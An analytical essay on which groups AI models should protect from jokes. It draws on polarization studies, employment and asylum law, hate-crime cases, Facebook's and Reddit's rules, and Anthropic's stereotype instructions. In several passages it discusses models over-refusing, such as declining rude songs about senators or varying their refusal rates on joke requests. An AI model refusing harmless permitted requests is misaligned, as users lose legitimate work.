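The political scientist Shanto Iyengar and two colleagues compared old and new surveys in *Affect, Not Ideology* (2012). In 1960, about one in twenty American partisans said they would be displeased if their child married a supporter of the other party. In 2010, about half of Republicans and a third of Democrats said they would be unhappy about it. Iyengar and Sean Westwood (2015) then asked people to award a scholarship to one of two fictitious students, whose CVs mentioned a Democratic or Republican youth club. About four in five partisans chose the student from their own party, and most still did so when the other student had better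 grades. Party affected their choices more than race did in a parallel version of the experiment. Iyengar and Westwood argue that this is because Americans feel pressure to suppress racial prejudice but hardly any to hide their contempt for the other party.

People can identify with a party without holding many political opinions. In *Ideologues without Issues* (2018), Lilliana Mason measured how strongly Americans identified as liberals or conservatives, separately from their positions on issues such as abortion and gun control. This identification predicted whether they would object to befriending, marrying or living next door to someone from the other side better than their positions did. Mason also argues that American parties have become more divisive because party now lines up with race, religion and where people live. If she is right, a joke about Republicans and their pickup trucks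 may mock rural people, and a model could mistake it for political satire.

These studies make it hard to claim that political affiliation is only a set of opinions, but some of the hostility they measure may be aimed at politicians. James Druckman and Matthew Levendusky (2019) found that when pollsters ask Americans about "the other party", most think of its politicians, and that people feel less hostile towards its ordinary voters. Jokes about "Democrats" are probably ambiguous in the same way. A model can often avoid this by choosing a target that fits the complaint. For example, a joke in which the Democrats set up a committee to find out why voters dislike committees is clearly about the organisation, and works just as well without mocking its voters.

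### Political opinion in law

International law gives political opinion more protection from discrimination than from hatred. Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on these rights, requires states to ban discrimination on grounds that include "political or other opinion". Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights has the same phrase. Both lists are open, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Discrimination* notes that the main human rights treaties give examples of forbidden grounds without defining discrimination. But Article 20(2) of the Covenant requires states to prohibit the advocacy of hatred only if the hatred is national, racial or religious. A state must therefore protect a socialist from an employer who won't hire socialists, but Article 20(2) does not require it to prohibit the advocacy of hatred against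 socialists.

This split is defensible because firing people for how they vote adds nothing to public debate, whereas hatred of a political group is hard to separate from opposition to its aims. Not every country follows it. Brown lists Australia's federal criminal code among the hate speech laws that cover politics.

OpenAI's list seems to fit the Covenant better than Anthropic's. Both lists omit political opinion. The Covenant also omits it when dealing with hateful content, the subject of OpenAI's rule, but includes it when dealing with discrimination, which Anthropic's list governs.

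The hardest test of protection for political parties is a party whose own policies discriminate. A man named Redfearn drove disabled children and adults in Bradford for the contractor Serco, which considered him a "first-class employee". Most of his passengers were of Asian origin. In June 2004 he won a council seat for the British National Party, which then admitted only white people. According to Thompsons' *Political protection*, Serco dismissed him at the end of that month after unions and colleagues complained. Nobody had found fault with his work, and the complaints were about what might happen.

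Redfearn had worked there for less than a year, too short a time to claim unfair dismissal. British law waived the minimum period for people who lost their jobs over race, sex or religion, but not over politics. He claimed race discrimination instead and lost. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights held by four votes to three that the United Kingdom had violated his freedom of association. The majority called political parties essential to democracy and pointed out that this freedom also covers people whose views "offend, shock or disturb".

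In the ruling, the judges accepted that Redfearn's membership could have affected Serco's service and did not say that the company had to keep him. Strasbourg Observers' *Redfearn v. the United Kingdom* (2012) describes the main issue as the narrow question of whether he should have had the chance to challenge his dismissal at all. Britain has since changed the law so that employees who believe they lost their jobs over political opinion or affiliation can bring a claim no matter how briefly they have worked.

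The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Scottish Federation of Housing Associations v Polly Jones* shows that this exception has limits. Jones lost her job after asking permission to stand for Parliament. The exception did not help her because she accepted that her employer's refusal had nothing to do with her opinions or her party, and her contract required political neutrality.

None of this protects anyone from jokes. The Strasbourg court wanted Redfearn to have a hearing before he lost his livelihood, and a comedian's ridicule doesn't deprive him of his job or a hearing. A model could reasonably decline to help a company identify the BNP voters on its staff but still write a comedy routine mocking the BNP.

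### Five conditions for a protected belief

Britain's Equality Act does not list political affiliation, but it does protect "religious or philosophical belief", and claimants have tried to bring their politics in under that heading. The leading case, *Grainger Plc and Others v Nicholson* (2009), concerned a property company's head of sustainability, who said that he had lost his job because of his convictions about climate change. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that such convictions could qualify, and set out five conditions for a belief:

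- The person genuinely holds it.
- It is a belief, and more than an opinion based on the information available at the moment.
- It is about a weighty and substantial part of human life.
- It is reasonably cogent, serious, coherent and important.
- It deserves respect in a democratic society, is compatible with human dignity and doesn't conflict with other people's fundamental rights.

Environmentalism passes, though it is a slightly awkward fit because climate change is a scientific finding, and scientific findings depend on the information available. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *The Grainger case* (2010), the decision did not entirely settle how the law should treat beliefs about scientific evidence. It seems to have helped Nicholson that he drew moral conclusions from the science about how people should live. Someone who accepts the temperature record but still flies abroad every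 month would have a weaker claim.

Tribunals have disagreed about whether socialist beliefs are protected. Keith Henderson, a regional organiser for the GMB trade union, relied on his "left-wing democratic socialist beliefs", which included a belief in workers' participation in running factories (Law & Religion UK, *Is socialism a “protected belief”?*, 2015). The appeal tribunal agreed that these beliefs qualified, but found that the union had dismissed him fairly for unrelated reasons (National Secular Society, *Tribunal*, 2015). In an earlier case, a tribunal applied the same conditions to four members of the Socialist Party and decided that Marxism or Trotskyism was not a philosophical belief. The dispute began with a leaflet that some members of their union found offensive (theHRDIRECTOR, *Belief in Marxism/Trotskyism not protected by Regulations*). The difference between these results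 is strange, because Marxism, despite its many faults, is serious and systematic.

Support for a party is less likely to qualify as a philosophical belief than a political philosophy is. When Parliament debated the definition, the minister Baroness Scotland said that support for a political party and belief in the supreme nature of the Jedi Knights might not count. In a later Scottish case, a tribunal accepted a man's belief in Scottish independence but not his support for the Scottish National Party, which he supported mainly as a means to independence. A list of policies isn't enough either. Mondaq's *Tribunal rules pro Brexit views are not philosophical beliefs* describes a member of the UK Independence Party who relied on four positions, including leaving the EU and opposing halal slaughter, and lost. The line isn't completely firm, though. The Law Society of Scotland's *Belief in the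 system* mentions a case where a tribunal thought that strong identification with a party and active work for it could qualify, but membership alone could not.

The fullest application of the five conditions is *McClung v Doosan Babcock Ltd* (2022), in which the Employment Tribunals (Scotland) considered a man who had supported the Glasgow football club Rangers for 42 years. He spent most of his income after bills on matches and said the club was as important to him as church is to religious people. Judge Wiseman accepted that he was sincere but rejected his claim on the other four conditions. She reasoned that wanting a team to win is different from believing that something is true, and she compared him to the supporter of a political party. She found that his attachment mattered greatly to him but had no larger consequences for humanity. She also found that it did not form a coherent outlook,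 since Rangers fans necessarily share only a wish for the club to do well.

The judge's reasoning on democratic respect is less convincing. Donald Ross, one of the three parties McClung was suing, did not dispute that football support was worthy of respect. The judge still counted this condition against McClung, partly because academics had studied veganism and the government of countries, though they have also written a great deal about football fans.

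Whether football fans are protected could depend on context. Legal Island's *McClung v Doosan Babcock Ltd & Others [2022]* suggests that in Northern Ireland, support for Rangers might have been protected as a political opinion. In the rest of the UK, an employer can probably reject job applicants because of the club they support. Morton Fraser MacRoberts (2025) discuss a judgment that gives the example of an employer lawfully rejecting a Tottenham Hotspur season ticket holder to keep the peace in the office.

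The McClung case also shows a problem with using these conditions for jokes, which is that they assess the quality of a belief, while the harm of demeaning jokes depends largely on what other people assume. McClung told the tribunal that most Rangers fans are Protestant, loyal to the Queen and in favour of the Union, and that he had heard sectarian mockery of the 1971 disaster that killed 66 people at the club's stadium. The judge left religion and politics out of her definition of a fan because plenty of fans don't fit that description. She was right to, since the question was what McClung believed. But people who mock Rangers fans as bigoted Protestants do so whatever each fan believes.

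The condition on democratic respect could still be useful to a developer, because it gives a principled reason to protect socialists without protecting neo-Nazis, which a bare reference to "political belief" does not. In a 2021 case on gender-critical beliefs, the appeal tribunal held that only beliefs comparable to Nazism or totalitarianism fail the condition. *Oscar Davies acts in important Employment Appeal Tribunal case on political belief*, from Garden Court Chambers, describes a case in which a tribunal held that a claimant's version of English nationalism, which had no place for Muslims in Britain, failed it. The drawback is that somebody has to judge which creeds deserve respect. Judges have to publish their reasons, but a model making the same judgment during a conversation usually doesn't.

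### Movements without a membership list

Unlike parties and football clubs, the environmental movement has no list of members. In *The concept of social movement*, the sociologist Mario Diani (1992) compared leading scholars' definitions and found they largely agreed that a movement is a network of informal interactions among people, groups and organisations that take part in a political or cultural conflict and share an identity.

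On this definition, Greenpeace is only one part of the environmental movement, and a green party can belong to it too. A man who insulates his loft to save money does not belong, because he has no contact with the network and doesn't think of himself as part of it. In a later textbook with Donatella della Porta, Diani pointed out that movements, strictly speaking, have participants instead of members. This gives a sensible answer to who belongs, but participation comes in degrees, and someone who went to one climate march in 2019 is neither clearly in nor clearly out.

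It is also unclear who is responsible for what a movement does. In *The Tripartite Model*, Stephanie Collins (2019) divides groups into three kinds. She uses "collective" only for groups with a procedure for making decisions. The UK's Conservative Party is a collective. Conservatives in general are a "coalition", because they share goals and are disposed to work together but cannot make decisions as a group. Any other set of agents is a "combination", and her example in *Precis of Group Duties* is humankind.

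Collins argues that only groups that can make decisions have moral duties of their own. Anyone who fulfils a duty earns some moral credit, and earning credit requires acting for the right reasons, which requires making a decision. Coalitions can't make decisions, so they can't have duties. A columnist's claim that conservatives have a duty to defend democracy makes sense only as a claim about each conservative, who should take into account what the others are doing.

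The argument is about duties, but it also applies to a common type of joke. In October 2022 two activists from the group Just Stop Oil threw soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* in London's National Gallery. The organisation backed the protest and can deserve ridicule for it. But a joke that "environmentalists" can't see a sunflower without reaching for a tin of tomato soup also blames people in the wider movement who had no say in the protest, many of whom were embarrassed by it. The unfairness is minor, since jokes exaggerate, but a model's joke will usually be fairer, and often funnier, if it names the organisation.

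In *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, Anne Schwenkenbecher objects that Collins's three types of group don't always bring the promised clarity when applied to real groups. The environmental movement supports her objection. Its participants look like a coalition when they campaign to cut emissions, but like a combination on nuclear power, which they disagree about bitterly. The movement also contains dozens of organisations that each make decisions.

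Unclear membership is much more dangerous in a law that punishes people than in a rule that protects them. In November 2023 Russia's Supreme Court banned the "international LGBT movement" as extremist, although no organisation of that name existed. Without a list of members, prosecutors could treat almost anyone as a participant, and they have since charged the staff of a bar. If a model defines environmentalists too broadly when protecting them from mockery, the worst result is that it declines to write a joke.

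### How asylum law tests a loose collective

Refugee law protects people who face persecution for their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a "particular social group". The last category is very vague, so immigration judges have had to decide for decades what makes a loose collection of people a group, and refugees' lives can depend on their decisions.

The most influential American answer comes from *Matter of Acosta* (1985), a decision by the Board of Immigration Appeals, which hears appeals from US immigration courts. Acosta drove a taxi in San Salvador and had helped found a drivers' cooperative. Guerrillas wanted the drivers to join work stoppages, killed several who refused, and threatened him. He argued that the drivers were a particular social group. The Board applied a rule of legal interpretation that a general term in a list refers to the same kind of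 thing as the specific terms. It reasoned that people either cannot change their race, religion, nationality or political opinion or should not have to. Members of a particular social group must therefore share such a trait, for example sex, family ties or some past experience. The Board rejected Acosta's argument because taxi drivers can find other work.

A model could interpret OpenAI's "etc." in the same way, by identifying what the five traits before it have in common. The Board's answer would cover caste and nationality but not chess. It would probably also cover politics, because the Board regarded political opinion as something people should not have to give up. This would surprise readers who assume that American law treats politics as a mere preference.

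The Board later added two requirements, which it restated in two decisions in 2014. It must be clear who belongs to the group, and the society in question must recognise the group as distinct. One of the 2014 decisions was about a man who had left the Mara 18 gang in El Salvador. He met the Acosta test because nobody can undo having been in a gang. But the Board found the category too diffuse, because it included both hardened criminals and people who had joined as children and quickly left. It also saw too little evidence that Salvadorans regarded former gang members as a distinct group.

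Both additions have drawn criticism. An early version of the recognition requirement said that a group had to be socially visible. In a 2009 case about defectors from a violent Kenyan sect, the federal judge Richard Posner objected that people hunted by killers try not to be visible. The requirement of clear boundaries can also exclude very large groups. In 2025 the Board held that a group defined only by sex and nationality was too broad, although in Acosta it had given sex as an example of a suitable trait. The UN refugee agency is more lenient and accepts a group that meets either the Acosta standard or the social recognition standard.

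The table applies the American requirements to the test cases. The entries are estimates, and a court would want evidence.

| Target | Can't change, or shouldn't have to | Clear boundaries | Society recognises the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholics | Yes | Yes by baptism, less so by belief | Yes |
| Republican and Democratic voters | Yes, where the vote expresses a conviction | Yes in states that register voters by party | Yes |
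| Socialists | Yes | No | Yes |
| Environmental activists | Yes, for the committed | No | Yes |
| Goths | Arguable | No | Yes |
| Chess players | No | Yes, for players with an official rating | Barely |

Rated chess players are the most clearly defined group, because a federation publishes a rating for each of them. They seem to need little protection from mockery, which suggests that clear boundaries are a poor guide to which groups need it. An asylum court has a reason to want clear boundaries, since it must decide whether to admit a particular person. A model asked for jokes about goths doesn't have to decide whether a particular person is a goth.

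The recognition standard transfers better to mockery, because people can only mock a group they have some idea of. Goths also meet this standard better than they meet the others.

### The killing of Sophie Lancaster

In August 2007 a group of teenagers attacked Sophie Lancaster and her boyfriend, Robert Maltby, in a park in Bacup, Lancashire. They beat Maltby unconscious, then attacked Lancaster when she cradled his head and begged them to stop. She died in hospital at the age of 20. The couple dressed as goths, and the attackers had no other known reason to choose them. One attacker boasted afterwards about the "moshers" they had left in the park. Moshers are strictly fans of heavier music, so the attackers had the subculture slightly wrong, but their mistake did not protect the couple.

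The judge who sentenced Lancaster's killers called the attack a hate crime. English law did not classify it as one, because the laws that increase sentences for hostility cover only race, religion, sexual orientation, disability and transgender identity. Lancaster's mother, Sylvia, campaigned for years to change this. In April 2013 Greater Manchester Police began recording attacks on goths, punks, emos and other "alternative subcultures" as hate crimes. Recording helps officers see patterns and offer victims suitable support, but it doesn't increase sentences. In 2021 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, decided against adding alternative subcultures to the law.

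In *Goth* (2002), the sociologist Paul Hodkinson, himself a goth, gives four signs that distinguish a subculture from a group of people with similar taste. Its style stays recognisable across towns and decades, its participants feel that they belong together, the scene takes up much of their time and friendships, and they run many of its shops, clubs and magazines themselves. Serious chess players meet most of these conditions too, but strangers don't shout at them in the street as they do at goths.

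Garland and Hodkinson (2014) interviewed goths and people with similar styles about harassment and found that many regarded verbal abuse from strangers as a normal part of going out. Much of the abuse ridiculed their appearance. Mockery is therefore the most common form of mistreatment for this group, and for a few people it has preceded a beating. There is good reason for a model to avoid jokes that simply call goths freaks, because people shout the same thing at them from passing cars. Jokes about a goth on a beach holiday, or one who has to explain to her grandmother that nobody has died, don't depend on that contempt, and goths tell many such jokes themselves.

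It doesn't follow that developers should add "subculture" to their lists, because that would protect football hooligans, pick-up artists and people who collect Nazi memorabilia as well as punks and goths. Greater Manchester Police avoided most of this problem because it was recording attacks, which are crimes whoever the victim is, so it didn't need the label "hate crime" to show that they were wrong. The case against a joke would depend entirely on whether its target needs protection, because a joke about a group that doesn't need it isn't a wrong.

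### When the police are a social group

Instead of adding subcultures one at a time, a policy could end its list with a general phrase such as "or any other social group". Russia did this in Article 282 of its criminal code, which punished people for inciting hatred or humiliating others on grounds of gender, race, ethnic origin, language, background, religion or "membership of a social group". The phrase protected the police, among other groups, though it could also have protected goths or gay people.

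In February 2007, during a regional election campaign, police in Syktyvkar searched the office of a newspaper that supported an opposition politician. A young blogger named Savva Terentyev responded with a comment on an acquaintance's blog. He wrote that only "lowbrows and hoodlums" join the police, and that every Russian city should have an oven on its main square, like at Auschwitz, to burn "infidel cops" twice a day. He later apologised to former concentration camp prisoners and to honest officers. By his own count, at most 25 people had read the comment before the authorities opened a case against him.

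A court convicted Terentyev of inciting hatred of a social group and gave him a one-year suspended prison sentence. It reasoned that Russia's police officers are a large social group because they share the work of protecting people and property from crime. Terentyev objected that legislators had meant the law for minorities and vulnerable groups. His appeal failed, and two years later Russia's Constitutional Court refused to hear a complaint that the term "social group" was too vague.

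The European Court of Human Rights (2018), in *Case of Savva Terentyev v. Russia*, found that Terentyev's conviction had violated his freedom of expression, though it accepted that calling the police a social group "does not conflict with the natural meaning of the words". Most philosophers of social groups would have to agree with that description, because police officers have ranks and duties, they commit themselves to acting together, and strangers treat them differently as soon as they see the uniform.

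The Russian courts never explained why the police needed more protection than anyone else. The Strasbourg judges thought the police were hardly a minority with a history of oppression, and that officers of the state should be especially tolerant of offensive speech unless it exposes them to a real risk of violence. The judges found no such risk. They read the passage about ovens as a "provocative metaphor" for ridding the force of corrupt officers, though they made clear that they did not approve of it. Rafał Mizerski writes in *Commentary on the judgment of the European Court of Human Rights* that the Court had never before considered at such length whom hate speech law should protect.

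The Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe warned in its 2009 guide to hate crime laws, which the judgment quotes, that the term "social group" might cover police officers or politicians, and that a law protecting them can fail the people who are really in danger. Terentyev had left Russia by the time the European Court of Human Rights ruled. Estonia granted him political asylum in July 2011, according to The Barents Observer's *Russia’s first blogger convicted for extremism wins support*.

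A chatbot can reason as the Syktyvkar court did. If a model has learned to be careful with "groups" and its list of them ends in "etc.", it may decline to write a rude song about traffic wardens, senators or billionaires, all of whom are groups by most definitions. Google's wording for additions to its list would prevent this, because it requires a connection to systemic discrimination or marginalization, which senators, for example, don't have.

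## Subgroups, mixed traits and majority groups

Every developer's list of protected groups includes women but not senators, so the lists don't settle whether a model may mock female senators. Most jokes give their target more than one trait, so a list of traits needs a rule for combinations. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published one. Facebook had to write one years earlier for its human reviewers, and its bad results make it worth studying.

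### White men and Black children

*Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech* (Angwin and Grassegger, 2017) described internal documents that the news organisation ProPublica had reviewed. One was a training slide with a question about which group Facebook protected from hate speech. The options were female drivers, Black children and white men, and the correct answer was white men.

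At the time, Facebook protected eight traits, including race, sex and religious affiliation. A target described by two protected traits was still protected, but if one of the traits was unprotected, Facebook called the target a "subset" and let users say much more about it. According to The Week's *Facebook teaches its censors to protect 'white men' from hate speech*, the unprotected traits included age, occupation, social class and appearance. The table applies this rule and Meta's current rule to some examples.

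| How a post describes the target | Example | Facebook, 2017 | Meta, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One protected trait | Catholics | Protected | Protected |
| Two protected traits | White men | Protected | Protected |
| A protected trait and age | Black children | Not protected | Protected |
| A protected trait and occupation | Indian taxi drivers | Not protected | Partly protected |
| A protected trait and some other trait | Female drivers, Catholic Republicans | Not protected | Probably in part |
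| One unprotected trait | Chess players | Not protected | Not protected |
| Two unprotected traits | Teenage goths | Not protected | Not protected |

Under its 2017 rule, Facebook protected a group only if every trait in the group's description was on its list of protected traits. Adding a trait to a description could therefore remove protection but never create it. Someone who wanted to insult Catholics could get around the rule by insulting Catholic drivers. The rule protected Black children from posts that insulted Black people in general, but not from posts that insulted Black children in particular.

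Clay Higgins, a US congressman, called for the killing of all "radicalized" Muslims, and Facebook left his post up because the adjective limited it to a subset of Muslims. The poet and activist Didi Delgado wrote that all white people are racist, and Facebook deleted the post and disabled her account for a week. The exception for subsets may also have helped Donald Trump's campaign proposal to ban Muslim immigration. Mark Zuckerberg had allowed the proposal as political speech, but Colorlines' *The 3 Quotes You Have to Read* repeats a suggestion from a person close to Facebook's decisions that it could count as an attack on Muslim immigrants rather than on Muslims.

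The rule looked neutral because it favoured no race or sex. Facebook wanted one standard for the whole world, and reviewers could apply this one in seconds without knowing the history of the country a post came from. Facebook had left out subsets because some of them, such as female drivers, didn't seem especially sensitive, and because it allowed speech by default.

The slide reflected two separate decisions, one about which traits to protect and one about how to treat combinations of them. Facebook protected white men because it protected every race and both sexes, a consequence that Techdirt's *Facebook 'Hate Speech' Rules Protect Races And Sexes* considered unavoidable. It left out Black children because it protected a combined group only if every trait was protected, and age was not. A company can change either decision without changing the other. Facebook soon added age to its list,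 which covered Black children and left white men protected. But the combination rule still excluded other groups. ProPublica's *Facebook’s Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules* pointed out that users could still attack poor children, beautiful women and Indian taxi drivers.

The "and" rule is based on the assumption that a remark is less prejudiced when an unprotected trait is part of the description. This is sometimes true, since a complaint about Catholic landlords may well be about rent. But a contemptuous remark about Black children is rarely about their age, and counting the traits in the description can't distinguish the two cases.

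An "or" rule, under which one protected trait is enough, would protect too many people. Everybody has a race and a sex, so anyone would gain protection as soon as a joke mentioned either. For example, a model following this rule would have to be careful with jokes about male billionaires but not with jokes about billionaires in general.

The current standard of Meta, Facebook's parent company, falls between the two. It protects age when a post mentions it along with a protected characteristic. In the same situation, it gives "some protections", which it doesn't specify, to other unlisted traits such as occupation. It also makes an exception for groups "representing less than half of a group", presumably so that people can complain about "some Catholics". Read literally, this could again leave Black American children unprotected, since they are less than half of Black Americans. Because the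 exception appears only in the section on the most severe attacks, a literal reviewer would let a user compare a minority of Catholics to rats but not call them stupid, which can't be what Meta wants.

### Does the joke need the trait?

American employment law dealt with mixed traits long before Facebook did. In 1966 the Martin Marietta company turned away Ida Phillips because she had a child of preschool age. The company hired plenty of women, so the lower courts saw no sex discrimination. In 1971 the Supreme Court rejected this reasoning because the company did hire men with preschool children. Having a small child wasn't a protected trait, but the company held it only against women.

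For a joke, the equivalent question is whether it depends on the protected trait. The philosopher Luvell Anderson (2023) similarly argues in *Why so serious?* that a joke that refers to race is racial only if it also expresses a racial stereotype or the reference is crucial to understanding it. If replacing "black" with "Latino" leaves essentially the same joke, the joke doesn't depend on race.

Facebook's reviewers had no such test in 2017. ProPublica describes a photo of a Black man with a fried chicken bucket on his head, captioned in mock dialect with a line about food stamps. Facebook left it up because it contained no specific attack on a protected group. Under Anderson's definition, it is clearly a racial joke because its intended humor depends entirely on the stereotype.

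Jokes about Black drivers are a harder case. In one joke, a Black driver takes twenty minutes to park and then finds that he is outside the wrong house. The joke would work with any driver, so a model can write it without mentioning race. In another, a Black driver keeps his licence taped to the windscreen to save the police some time. This joke depends on his race, but it mocks the police. The test therefore needs a second question about whom the joke ridicules, because a joke can depend on a protected trait without demeaning the people who have it.

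The test also works better on single jokes than on sets. If a user asks for ten jokes about bad Black drivers, each might work equally well with a driver of any race, yet together they would suggest that Black people can't drive. A single joke about a female driver is enough to suggest the same about women, because the stereotype is already well known. The parking joke could be about a man with nothing else changed, but many people would still hear the original as another joke about women's driving. Anderson's condition about stereotypes covers this problem, which swapping the trait misses.

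A joke can use a protected trait as its setting while ridiculing something else. In one example, a Catholic Republican goes to confession and blames the previous administration. The joke needs confession, but it ridicules politicians' habit of blaming their predecessors and works just as well with a Democrat. It seems harmless to Catholics. Another joke, that Catholic Republicans oppose big government unless it's in Rome, needs both traits. The test doesn't determine whether it mocks political inconsistency or repeats the old accusation that Catholics obey a foreign ruler.

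Jokes about female chess players raise a similar difficulty. The international chess federation awards a separate title of woman grandmaster, which requires a rating 200 points lower than the open grandmaster title. A joke that the women's title comes with a discount depends on sex because the title is only for women. It may mock the federation for setting a lower standard or women for supposedly needing one. A player might also laugh at the joke from a teammate but not from a stranger.

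So the test requires a good deal of judgement, but it is still better than counting traits, because the reviewer or the model at least has to look at the joke.

### Two views of majorities

A rule for combined traits doesn't settle whether a policy should protect white men. A symmetrical policy that covers race protects every race, while an asymmetrical one protects only vulnerable groups. OpenAI's policy is symmetrical, as its example of the "No white people" advertisement shows, and so are the hate speech laws of Canada, France and the United Kingdom. Danielle Citron, a law professor who criticised Facebook's rule in 2017, told ProPublica that such colour-blindness will "protect the people who least need it".

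Many people seem to judge an insult's severity partly by which group it targets, even when the rules treat groups alike. In slides from a policy meeting, Facebook (2018) considered whether to treat gender differently from other protected traits. Its research had found that people regarded "boys are gross" as less severe than "the trans community is gross", but its standards forbade both. It had also removed a post declaring that men really are trash, and defended the removal to ProPublica by calling the post a gender-based attack. In December 2020 The Washington Post reported that Facebook was changing its software to give attacks on groups such as Black people, Muslims and gay people priority over contemptuous remarks about men, white people and Americans. The written rule still treated these groups alike, so users could still report those remarks.

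Disadvantage is the obvious reason for the asymmetrical view, but its defenders also argue from differences in power. The legal scholar Mari Matsuda wrote in 1989 that the law should tolerate hateful speech by members of subordinated groups against dominant ones. She accepted that white people might feel hurt when a Black speaker called them devils, but she thought the difference in power made the hurt much smaller and not a matter for the law.

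Few people think a poor and friendless racist is harmless, which suggests that harm doesn't depend only on the speaker's power. The philosopher Ishani Maitra imagines an older white man on a crowded subway train who calls an Arab woman a terrorist and tells her to go home, while the other passengers watch in silence. He may have no standing anywhere else, but their silence gives him some authority in that carriage. Silence could give the same authority to a Black passenger who called a white woman a devil.

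The two passengers' words still differ in the history behind them. Mary Kate McGowan, another philosopher, argues that ordinary speakers can do serious harm because their words draw on the norms of an unequal society. An insult also hurts more when its target hears it often. White Americans rarely hear slurs against themselves, and those slurs don't recall centuries of slavery and segregation. Incitement depends less on this history, because a preacher with devoted followers can get people killed by comparing any race to snakes.

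The better view therefore depends on the harm a rule is meant to prevent. There is good reason for a law against incitement to cover every race, and some reason for a rule against wounding insults to be stricter about vulnerable groups. Jokes wound far more often than they incite, so the case for the asymmetrical view is stronger in a policy on mockery than in criminal law.

A rule based on a group's power is difficult to word. In June 2020 the discussion site Reddit banned the promotion of hate against "marginalized or vulnerable groups". Why Evolution Is True's *Reddit bans “hate speech” but only against certain groups* (2020) quotes Reddit's explanation that the rule "does not protect groups of people who are in the majority". Reddit meant to exclude groups by power, but this wording excludes them by size. Women are a slight majority in the United States, and Black South Africans were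 a large one under apartheid. Majority status also depends on the country. Catholics are a majority in Poland and a minority in the United States, and Reddit has users in both.

The Future of Free Speech (2023) notes that Reddit excluded majorities from protection only at first. The revised rule denies protection to people who promote hate or disguise it as a complaint about discrimination. Reddit kept the phrase about marginalised or vulnerable groups, so its rule still leans towards the asymmetrical view. However, readers now have to decide who is vulnerable.

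### Anthropic's instruction on stereotypes

Anthropic's Usage Policy has no clause on jokes about groups, but its system prompts do. These are standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation begins, and Anthropic publishes the ones it uses in the Claude apps. *What makes Claude Claude?* (Carrigan, 2024) reproduces the March 2024 prompt, which includes the statement that Claude "doesn't engage in stereotyping, including the negative stereotyping of majority groups". Amanda Askell explained that Anthropic didn't want Claude to stereotype anyone, but had found it less likely to identify harmful stereotyping of majorities. The clause was a correction to the model's behaviour and didn't imply that majorities are especially vulnerable.

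The current wording is milder and mentions jokes. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated September 1, says Claude should be "wary of humor or creative content built on stereotypes", explicitly including stereotypes of majorities. The November prompt for Claude Opus 5 has the same sentence. Being wary presumably doesn't mean refusing. The October 30 prompt for Opus 5 tells the model to decline only when helping would create a specific risk of serious harm, and adds that merely edgy or playful requests don't meet that bar.

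The word "majority" is as vague here as it was in Reddit's rule, but the vagueness matters less. Reddit's rule excluded majorities from protection, so it mattered whether women counted as one. Anthropic's instruction covers majorities as well as everyone else, so it applies to women either way.

Anthropic's sentence also avoids the problem of combinations because it doesn't list traits. It covers a joke that stereotypes female drivers, whether or not driving is a protected trait. But the instruction is very broad. It also covers stereotypes of gloomy goths and absent-minded chess players, and a model equally wary of every stereotype would be tedious to talk to. The sentence doesn't specify which stereotypes deserve more caution, so Claude has to learn that in training.

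Anthropic places the sentence in a section on even-handedness, among instructions about political arguments and opinions. This suggests that Anthropic is concerned with more than harm to the majority. If a model writes jokes about men but lectures a user who asks for jokes about women, the user may well conclude that the model has taken a political side, even if no man was hurt.

### Punching up and punching down

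Comedians have their own version of the asymmetrical view. They are usually advised to "punch up," which means mocking people with more power than themselves, and not to "punch down" at people with less. This advice explains why a joke about the pope seems fairer than one about an altar boy. Unlike Reddit's rule, it is based on power rather than group size.

But rank depends on the setting. Freddie deBoer, in *There is No Such Thing as "Punching Up" or "Punching Down"*, gives the example of university teachers on insecure contracts and their students. The teachers decide the grades, but student protests and angry parents are a serious risk to them, so it isn't clear who is punching up when one complains about the other. DeBoer concludes that there are many kinds of power and that sorting them into up and down is childish. That goes a little far, since a dictator clearly ranks above his prisoner.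 But most test cases in this area are closer to the teacher and the student. A Republican may have allies in the White House but be isolated in her sociology department, and a chess player who runs a company may once have been the easiest target in his school.

Mixed traits make ranking even harder. Jokes about trailer parks and "white trash" punch down by any ordinary standard, because their targets have very little power despite belonging to the majority race. Facebook's 2017 rule protected white men but not poor white men, because social class wasn't on its list. An asymmetrical list of races would also leave out poor white people, because they are white.

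Another argument is that some punching down is good for its targets. In *Wisecracks*, a book on the ethics of everyday humour, the philosopher David Shoemaker observes that teasing can express affection. According to The Critic, he asks whether declaring a group such as disabled people "beyond mockery" might itself exclude them. He also defends some jokes that play with stereotypes. Morreall, reviewing the book, quotes his view that such jokes can be subversive because they caricature what bigots believe, though Shoemaker admits they can also be racist or sexist.

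These points apply less well to a chatbot than to friends. In their conversation about the book, Franken and Shoemaker discuss wisecracks as an essentially interpersonal kind of humour, part of everyday talk between people. A disabled man whose friends tease him about his wheelchair knows from how they otherwise treat him that they care about him, but when a user asks a model for twenty wheelchair jokes, the model has no information about who will read them. Skilful wording can make up for some of this missing context, and a model can supply it, though it can't see how the target reacts. Anderson's earlier paper *Roasting Ethics* (2020) proposes that a successful roast draws attention away from the content of the insults and towards how they are made, and that it turns nasty when this fails.

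It is also unclear whose social rank determines whether a joke punches up or down when a model writes it. A model has no race or social class, so the relevant rank is presumably the user's. A user can claim to belong to the group the joke is about, and this may change what the model writes, but anyone can make that claim, even falsely.

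## What tests show about jokes on identity groups

Models respond differently to requests for jokes about a group when someone claims to belong to it. In one test, GPT-4o refused far fewer requests for jokes about fat people when the person telling the joke was also fat. Researchers usually measure such differences with paired prompts, such as OpenAI's two requests for a roommate advertisement.

This method of testing jokes comes from counterfactual fairness, an idea Matt Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017. A decision about a person is fair in this sense if changing only a sensitive attribute, such as the person's race, would not have changed the decision. To apply this to jokes, a tester asks a model for a joke about lazy lawyers, asks again with "janitors" in place of "lawyers", and compares the answers.

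A difference between two answers doesn't always mean much, because trivial changes of wording also change models' answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave 919 medical exam questions to DeepSeek-R1. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers, and rewording a sentence changed 14.1%. A tester who had tried only the gender swap might have accused the model of sexism. Sensitivity to wording might explain a gap of three or four percentage points in the studies of jokes, but the largest gaps are much too big for that.

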